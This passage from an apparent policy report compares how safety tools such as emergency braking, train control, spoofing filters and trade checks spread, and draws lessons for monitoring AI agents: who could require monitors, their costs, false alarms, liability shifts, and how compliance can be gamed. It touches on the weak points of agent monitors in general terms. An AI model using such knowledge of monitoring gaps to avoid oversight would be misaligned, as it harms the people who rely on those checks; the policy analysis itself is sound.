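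The 33 airlines with a programme operated about 5,560 of the 7,330 aircraft counted in that FAA report, or 76%, though they may not have equipped every plane. Only three airlines with 15 or fewer aircraft had a programme. Airlines without one most often cited their small size, the cost, or planes that were too old for the equipment. But FedEx, with 376 aircraft, and SkyWest, with 295, had no programme either. If agent monitoring followed the same pattern, most agents could be monitored even though most companies had no monitor.

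By 2026, 57 operators had approved programmes and four more were waiting for approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. The 57 aren't directly comparable with the 33 airlines in 2011, because they include other kinds of operator.

Since 2005, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has called for airlines to monitor flight data on planes above 27 tonnes. European regulators made this compulsory, while the United States kept its programme voluntary.

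Airlines clearly found some dangers through flight-data monitoring. One airline noticed unusually steep descents towards a particular runway, traced them to the route set by air traffic control and shared its findings with the FAA, which changed the approach. Nobody can say how much monitoring contributed to the large decline in fatal airline accidents in the United States after the 1990s, because cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved in the same years.

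Records also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in records from roughly the previous three years.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is the only one of the four tools that watches for a failure and intervenes by itself. It uses sensors to detect when the car is about to hit something, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Carmakers pay for it and can pass the cost on to buyers. It benefits people in the car and in the car ahead, and many newer systems also benefit pedestrians.

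In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, challenged carmakers to make automatic emergency braking standard. Six months later, 20 companies with more than 99% of the American market promised to do so by September 2022, according to IIHS (2016). Breaking the promise carried no legal penalty. But NHTSA was still working on regulation, and estimated that making the system standard through a rule would take three years longer. The agency also planned to include braking systems in its safety ratings from the 2018 model year.

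Each carmaker published annual progress figures on a government website, and Consumer Reports helped track them. Ten companies had put automatic emergency braking in more than half of the vehicles they built in the year to August 2018 (NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*). Two years later, ten had passed 95%, but five were still below half (IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020)).

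The slower companies caught up near the deadline. Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors rose from 73% to 98% the next year, and by then all 20 companies had met the target for lighter vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). General Motors had equipped just 6% of its heavier pickups and vans, which had a later deadline.

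MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study of 98 million vehicles in which automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. Systems that also detect pedestrians cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 9%. The researchers knew which cars had a system but not whether the driver had switched it off, so systems that are left on may do somewhat better.

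The promise set a low standard. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, so a car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 could qualify. Most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives this low standard as one of the reasons for issuing a rule. About 90% of new light vehicles in 2022 had automatic emergency braking, but only about 65% met the tests in NHTSA's ratings programme.

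The agency also doubted that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly, because the feature protects people outside the car, which is another case of the external harm problem. Even electronic stability control, which protects a car's own occupants, had reached only about 70% of vehicles while NHTSA relied on ratings to promote it.

The 2024 rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. It would cost $354 million a year, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report on Boursorama.

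Large carmakers currently have until September 2029 to comply. Their trade group sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

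Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Carmakers also say the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. They have an interest in a weaker rule, but false alarms can cause crashes, for example when a car brakes for a shadow.

The voluntary promise put a basic system in nearly every new car at least six years before the rule's deadline, but it didn't ensure that the system worked at high speed or in the dark.

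### Which of these conditions exist for AI agents

Four conditions seem to have helped these tools spread: a gatekeeper that could refuse or penalise companies without the tool, a loss that fell on whoever could prevent it, a low cost, and compliance that was easy to check. Tools that met more of these conditions spread faster.

| | Gatekeeper | Loss falls on whoever can prevent it | Cost to the adopter | Easy to check? |
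|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | Card networks | Yes, by contract | A few hundred dollars a terminal | Yes, at every payment |
| Web encryption | Browser makers | Partly, through lost visitors | Close to zero | Yes, at every visit |
| Flight-data monitoring | None | Not through the programme, which limited punishment | High for small airlines | Partly, through FAA approval |
| Emergency braking | None, but ratings and a possible rule | Partly, through ordinary liability | Moderate | Presence yes, quality less so |
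| AI agents in 2026 | Possible, but not yet established | Sometimes, through uncertain lawsuits | Often low for computation, high for review | Records and simple blocks yes, detection no |

Agent monitoring comes closest to meeting the condition on cost. Checking an agent's actions against fixed rules costs very little, and Anthropic's decision to stop charging most Claude Code subscribers for its classifier resembles the move to free certificates. But agent monitoring can produce 5,000 false alarms a year for staff to review, a burden that chip terminals don't place on shops. If monitors returned blocked actions to the agent to fix, instead of sending them to an employee, their cost would be closer to that of the successful tools.

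A gatekeeper could also check automatically that an agent produces traces in a common format, or that a payment above a set amount waits for approval, but it couldn't easily confirm that a monitor catches 60% of failures instead of 35%. As with emergency braking, companies would probably install something that meets a basic test, and quality would vary above that.

The model developer could act as gatekeeper, since it can cut off a customer's access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for most business deployments, so a shared requirement would reach most agents. But model developers have less leverage than browser makers or card networks, because a website can't choose its visitors' browser and few shops can refuse Visa. A deployer chooses its own model, and many keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. It could also run an open model that nobody can switch off.

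Suppose a developer makes $120,000 a year in profit from the company in the running example, whose unmonitored agent costs outsiders $1.2 million. If the developer required the monitor with the 2% false-alarm rate, the company would lose $105,000 a year and might move to a rival that didn't require it. The developer would rather lose this customer than serve it unmonitored only if it expected to bear more than 10% of the outsiders' losses. Under present law, a developer is rarely likely to bear that much for mistakes in a deployer's own business, such as a skipped identity check. That share is more plausible for break-ins and other failures that start in the model, especially after California's suit against OpenAI.

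The three developers could avoid losing customers to each other by adopting the same condition, though competition authorities might object to an agreement among rivals. A common technical standard would be easier to defend than a joint refusal to serve certain companies.

Developers could also copy the card networks' liability shift, which worked because it treated upgraded and non-upgraded shops differently. At least one large provider's contract makes the customer responsible for the AI's mistakes whether or not the customer monitors the agent, so it gives no extra reward for monitoring. Suppose the example company expects to pay 12.5% of outsiders' losses. The monitor would cut the damages it pays from $150,000 to $60,000 a year, but buying the monitor would still leave the company $15,000 worse off. If the developer offered to pay half of a monitored customer's damages, the company would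 come out $15,000 ahead and buy the monitor. The offer would cost the developer $30,000 a year, which it might recover through higher prices or fewer damaging headlines.

Cloud platforms may be better placed to require safeguards. When an agent runs on a company's cloud account, the platform can control its access to data and tools, and moving a whole system to another cloud is usually harder than changing models. A platform could refuse to let an agent delete a database or send money unless it kept a trace and had a working stop button. Platforms also sell monitoring, so they have a reason to promote it. However, they may earn more by offering it as a paid extra than by requiring it and including it for free. They also have little reason to turn away a customer whose agent harms only strangers.

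The card networks could again be the gatekeepers for agents that buy things. Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for agent payments in 2025. They already decide who bears the loss from a disputed payment, so they could assign it to companies whose agents lack a trace or a spending limit. When a bank's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, no comparable network can make the bank bear the loss.

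## Other industries: safety tools that stalled until a rule, and what the rule achieved

Some safety tools stay rare or incomplete for decades when nobody can make companies adopt them. Most network operators still don't have to filter out traffic with forged sender addresses, and at least a fifth of the networks tested let it through. American railways didn't finish putting automatic train control on every required line until 2020, 12 years after Congress ordered it. Brokers have had to run automated checks on their trades since 2011, but one nearly went bankrupt the next year because its checks didn't work. Truckers have had to use electronic logs since 2017, and crashes don't seem to have fallen as a result.

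### Filtering forged internet traffic

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, which is easy to fake. Attackers overwhelm a victim by sending requests with the victim's address to many servers, which send their much larger replies to the victim.

Source address validation stops forged packets where they start. An internet provider drops any outgoing packet whose source address doesn't belong on its network. The internet's engineering standards body has recommended this since 2000.

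The provider pays for engineers' time and sometimes for hardware, and a mistake can cut off its own customers. It gains almost nothing, because its filter doesn't keep out forged traffic from other networks. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues add in *SAVing the Internet* (2020) that customers usually can't tell whether a provider filters, so filtering doesn't improve its reputation.

The longest record of adoption comes from CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego. Its volunteers run a program that tries to send forged packets from their current network. Home routers often block or rewrite such packets, so the fairest comparison over time uses only tests made without one. In one week of May 2006, 20.4% of networks let forged packets out from at least some of their addresses. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues report a share of 30.5% for the year to August 2019 in *Network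 Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*. The latest yearly tally in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* works out at 26%, or about 22% including tests from behind home routers. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so small changes mean little, but these figures show nothing like the rapid spread of web encryption.

Free riding explains much of this, since each operator saves money by leaving the filtering to others. The tipping described earlier can't help, because even the last network without a filter would gain nothing by adding one. Lone and colleagues also found that providers' revenue and subscription prices had no significant effect on how widely they filtered, which suggests that most providers that don't filter could afford to.

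Some operators neglect even the filtering that would benefit them, which fits the theory less well. Blocking incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside an operator's own network protects that operator. Yet 67% of networks had gaps in this filter, compared with 25% for the filter on outgoing packets.

Roughly three quarters of networks filter outgoing packets, even though they gain little from it. Professional norms probably explain some of this, and filtering is cheap on a simple network. Three quarters isn't enough to stop the attacks, because an attacker needs only a few unfiltered networks. Monitoring three quarters of AI agents would be a much better result, because monitoring an agent reduces accidental harm whatever other companies do.

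#### Notices, promises and grants

CAIDA emailed 1,877 private warnings between 2016 and 2018, with no visible effect. Public shaming seemed to work. After CAIDA began naming unfiltered networks on operators' public mailing lists in April 2018, the fixes it detected rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month.

A randomised trial casts doubt on that. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, studied 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out. They notified most of them, some privately and others through national computer-emergency teams or public mailing lists, and sent nothing to a control group. Some messages mentioned what other operators were doing or appealed to the reader's sense of fairness. Less than five months later, 32% of the operators that had received a plain notice seemed to have fixed the problem, the same share as in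 the control group.

Some of the apparent fixes may be faulty devices that someone switched off, but that would affect both groups equally. In Brazil, the public list did slightly better than no notice, but the researchers attribute the difference to chance because they tested so many combinations. Without a control group, the notices would have appeared to persuade a third of operators. Claims that a campaign or voluntary code has increased agent monitoring deserve similar suspicion when nearly every company is buying more software anyway.

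Only 32 operators answered the follow-up survey, so its results are a rough guide. Nine in ten already knew they had a gap. The most common reasons for not closing it were lack of technical knowledge and lack of time, at 30% each, and 18% feared downtime or slower service.

Promises haven't achieved much either. By August 2019, 159 organisations in an industry initiative called MANRS had publicly promised to filter. In tests that members had probably run themselves, 11% of their networks let forged packets out. In tests that more likely came from visitors, 25% did, slightly worse than the 22% for networks in general. The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to address filtering, but Luckie and colleagues found no observable effect.

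A network can also pass a test without filtering thoroughly. *Martians Among Us* (Anghel, Lone and colleagues, 2025) looked for networks that forwarded packets from addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Of the networks it found and could match with CAIDA's results, 63% had passed CAIDA's test.

#### Who could require filtering

Many small networks reach the internet through a single larger provider, which could filter out packets with forged source addresses without blocking legitimate traffic. By August 2019, 38% of all networks connected this way. CAIDA had tested 438 of them, and 21.5% still let forged packets out. The larger provider would be filtering for other people's benefit and might annoy a paying customer. A model developer that required its customers to monitor their agents would be in much the same position.

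Luckie and colleagues would rather have equipment makers turn filtering on by default, so that operators would have to make an effort to avoid it. Governments could encourage this through what they buy. The researchers heard anecdotally that a US programme for approving cloud services had planned to require filtering until cloud providers called it "too hard to implement". Many cloud providers sell protection against the attacks that filtering would prevent, and platforms that sell agent monitoring as an extra have a similar conflict of interest.

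Better technology may help. Scaglione, Furuness and colleagues (2026) simulated several filtering methods in *EZ-SAVE* and found one that caught most forged traffic while blocking little or no legitimate traffic. They cite a survey in which equipment vendors and operators wanted more evidence of this kind before adopting the newer methods. CAIDA was still sending out monthly lists of unfiltered networks in July 2026.

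### Automatic train control

Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed, and slows or stops it if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Like automatic emergency braking, it intervenes without waiting for a person.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, began calling for automatic train control around 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut. The NTSB could only make recommendations, and most railways declined to follow this one for almost 40 years. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railways until the end of 2015 to install train control on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

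Railways delayed positive train control for so long partly because they didn't bear all the harm from accidents. Federal law at the time capped the total that passengers could recover from one rail accident at $200 million, the amount the Chatsworth victims received. But the railways also had a reasonable economic argument. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and prevent only $440 million to $674 million in accident losses. The estimated cost was about 20 times the benefit, even counting the victims' losses.

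Companies are therefore sometimes slow to adopt a safety tool because it costs too much for what it does, not because they are ignoring other people's losses. Full monitoring could also cost more than it is worth for agents that do little harm.

Few railways were ready by the 2015 deadline. After railways warned that they would have to stop carrying passengers and chemicals, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. GAO reports that almost all railways received the extra two years. Meanwhile, in May 2015 a passenger train took a curve in Philadelphia at twice the speed limit, killing eight people, and in December 2017 another derailed near DuPont, Washington, killing three. The NTSB concluded that working train control would have prevented both accidents.

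Railways share tracks, so each company's trains also had to work with the others' equipment. The law covered 41 railways, including 28 commuter lines. Agents' traces pose the same problem, because a trace that passes through several systems is only as reliable as the least reliable of them.

By the end of June 2019, positive train control was running on about 50,300 miles, or 87% of the required total, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). Only about 223 miles remained at the end of September 2020. On 29 December, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles and that it had certified every railway's system. Freight railways say they spent more than $10 billion, or over $170,000 per required mile.

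The rule put train control on nearly all the track it covered, which was roughly two fifths of the network. It is too early to measure how many lives it has saved. The NTSB had counted about 300 deaths over 50 years in accidents that train control could have prevented, or about six a year, and most years had few or none. Train control also doesn't prevent collisions with cars at level crossings or detect failing equipment. In February 2023 an overheated wheel bearing derailed a freight train in East Palestine, Ohio, and the train spilled toxic chemicals.

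### Automated checks on stock trades

Trading software is more like an AI agent than a train is, because it acts faster than people can check and can move large sums by mistake. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name, and the brokers didn't check the orders first. If a customer's program went wrong and neither the customer nor the broker could pay, the loss could spread to other traders.

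The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010, partly to protect "other market participants" and the financial system, the law firm Seward & Kissel explains. Since 2011, brokers have had to establish, document and maintain controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The controls must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. Brokers must also regularly review whether the controls work.

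Knight Capital, then one of the largest American stock traders, was subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. A coding defect prevented its order system from registering filled orders, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent about four million and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The errors continued for 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

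Knight had several controls that day. The SEC's order describes how each one failed:

- An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- A monitoring tool showed the growing pile of shares, but it relied on staff to notice and raised no alarm.
- The account that received the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.

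A company could have the same three gaps in its agent monitoring and still answer truthfully in a survey that it has logs, a dashboard and a spending cap.

Knight had also reviewed its controls, as the rule required. According to Compliance Week, the review mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, but gave too little attention to risks such as a malfunction in the order system. A more useful test would have flooded a copy of the system with faulty orders to see whether anything stopped them.

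Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first penalty under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight's own loss was 38 times the penalty, so it already had a much stronger financial reason to maintain good controls than the SEC could give it. This makes it hard to blame the failure on disregard for harm to others. Knight seems to have underestimated the risk of a rare disaster, and a larger fine wouldn't necessarily have corrected that.

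Other brokers had controls that were too loose to be effective. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million after the SEC found that it had set some limits far too high. It allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. An inspection that checked only whether a limit existed would have missed the problem.

These cases don't prove that the rule failed, because only the failures become public and nobody publishes a count of the faulty orders that brokers' controls block. The rule also let the SEC penalise Knight for its poor controls without showing how much anyone else had lost, whereas a claimant suing for damages would have had to show this. But because the rule required only that controls be "reasonably designed", Knight judged its own controls, and the SEC tested that judgment only after the loss.

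### Electronic logs in trucks

American rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s to keep tired drivers off the road. For most of that time drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made the limits easy to break. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. This monitor only keeps records, so it can't stop a driver who goes over the limit.

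In 2012, Congress called for electronic logging devices in trucks, and the Department of Transportation published the final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, in December 2015. Truckers had to comply from December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The department expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

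*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021) tested whether that happened. Scott, Balthrop and Miller combined millions of roadside inspections with all crashes in federal records from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. They compared trucking companies of different sizes before the mandate, during the first months of light enforcement, and under strict enforcement. Many large companies already used the devices, so the mandate changed little for them. If the devices made driving safer, small companies should have improved relative to large ones.

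MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations of drivers' hours limits fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. But crashes didn't fall, and they rose by 11.6% among drivers who owned and ran a single truck and by 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, with a larger increase among the smaller companies.

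The likely explanation is that many truckers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving 12 hours at 60 mph and falsifying the log. Once the device enforced the legal limit of 11 hours, the driver would have to average more than 65 mph to earn the same. Scott and colleagues call this offense displacement, a criminology term for cases where stricter enforcement of one rule leads people to break another.

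The study covers only six months of strict enforcement. Freight demand was also strong in 2018, which probably put more trucks on the road, so the mandate may not have caused the whole increase in crashes. There is stronger evidence that the mandate failed to reduce crashes in the short run. Drivers may have been less tired but more hurried, and these effects may have roughly cancelled out.

The same thing could happen with rules for agent monitoring. If a regulator measured how quickly staff dealt with alerts, a company might have them approve alerts without reading them. If it counted only unauthorised payments, companies might pay less attention to unfairly rejected applicants. A regulator would have to track harm as well as compliance. That is harder for agents than for trucks, because the police record crashes but nobody records most unfair rejections.

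### The eight cases and AI agents

The table adds these four tools to the four that spread without a legal mandate.

| Tool | Who bears the loss without it | Is its quality visible? | Gatekeeper | Cost to the adopter | What triggered adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | Banks; from 2015, the side without the chip | Yes, at every payment | Card networks | A few hundred dollars a terminal | A change in who paid for fraud |
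| Web encryption | Mostly visitors | Yes, at every visit | Browser makers | Close to zero | Free certificates and browser warnings |
| Flight-data monitoring | Airlines and passengers | Partly, through FAA approval | None | High for small airlines | Protection from punishment, then pressure after a crash |
| Emergency braking | People in the car and other road users | Presence yes, performance only in tests | None | Moderate | A public promise, with a rule possible |
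| Source address validation | Other networks | Rarely | Larger providers, which seldom insist | Staff time and a risk of outages | Norms; no general rule |
| Positive train control | Railways, passengers and neighbours | Yes, through federal certification | None before the law | More than $10 billion for freight railways | A law after a fatal collision |
| Checks on trades | The broker, then other traders | Not until something fails | Brokers, for their customers' orders | Low for simple limits | An SEC rule |
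| Electronic truck logs | Drivers, trucking companies and other road users | Recording yes, effect on safety no | None before the law | Usually a few hundred dollars a truck each year | A law and strict enforcement |
| AI agents in 2026 | Deployers and outsiders, in varying shares | Records and simple blocks yes, detection no | Possible, but not yet established | Often low for computation, high for review | Savings and faster work; few rules so far |

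The clearest pattern is that the two tools whose gatekeepers insisted on adoption, chip cards and web encryption, spread fastest without a legal mandate. Larger internet providers could also act as gatekeepers but mostly haven't, so it isn't enough for a company to have the power to insist.

Who bears the loss seems to matter less. Knight Capital would have gained a great deal from a working limit on its orders but didn't have one, while most networks filter traffic even though this mainly protects others. How easily outsiders can judge a tool's quality matters more once a rule exists. Federal officials certified each train-control system before it counted as complete, whereas brokers largely assessed their own checks.

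AI agents most resemble trading software in their speed and in how hard it is to tell whether a control works. Monitoring them resembles source address validation when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Unlike network operators, many deployers would save money by monitoring their riskiest runs, so adoption will probably depend less on goodwill.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, and someone looking for a different pattern could probably find one. The cases were also chosen with hindsight from tools that became important enough to study, so they leave out safety devices that companies tried and abandoned. Most of the evidence is American, and all eight tools might have fared differently in a country with stronger regulators.

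The older technologies also changed more slowly. Railways could spend 12 years installing train control because trains in 2020 worked much as they had in 2008, but a monitor designed for today's agents could be obsolete within a year or two. However, a cloud platform can switch on a software check for thousands of customers in a day, without refitting physical equipment such as locomotives or petrol pumps.
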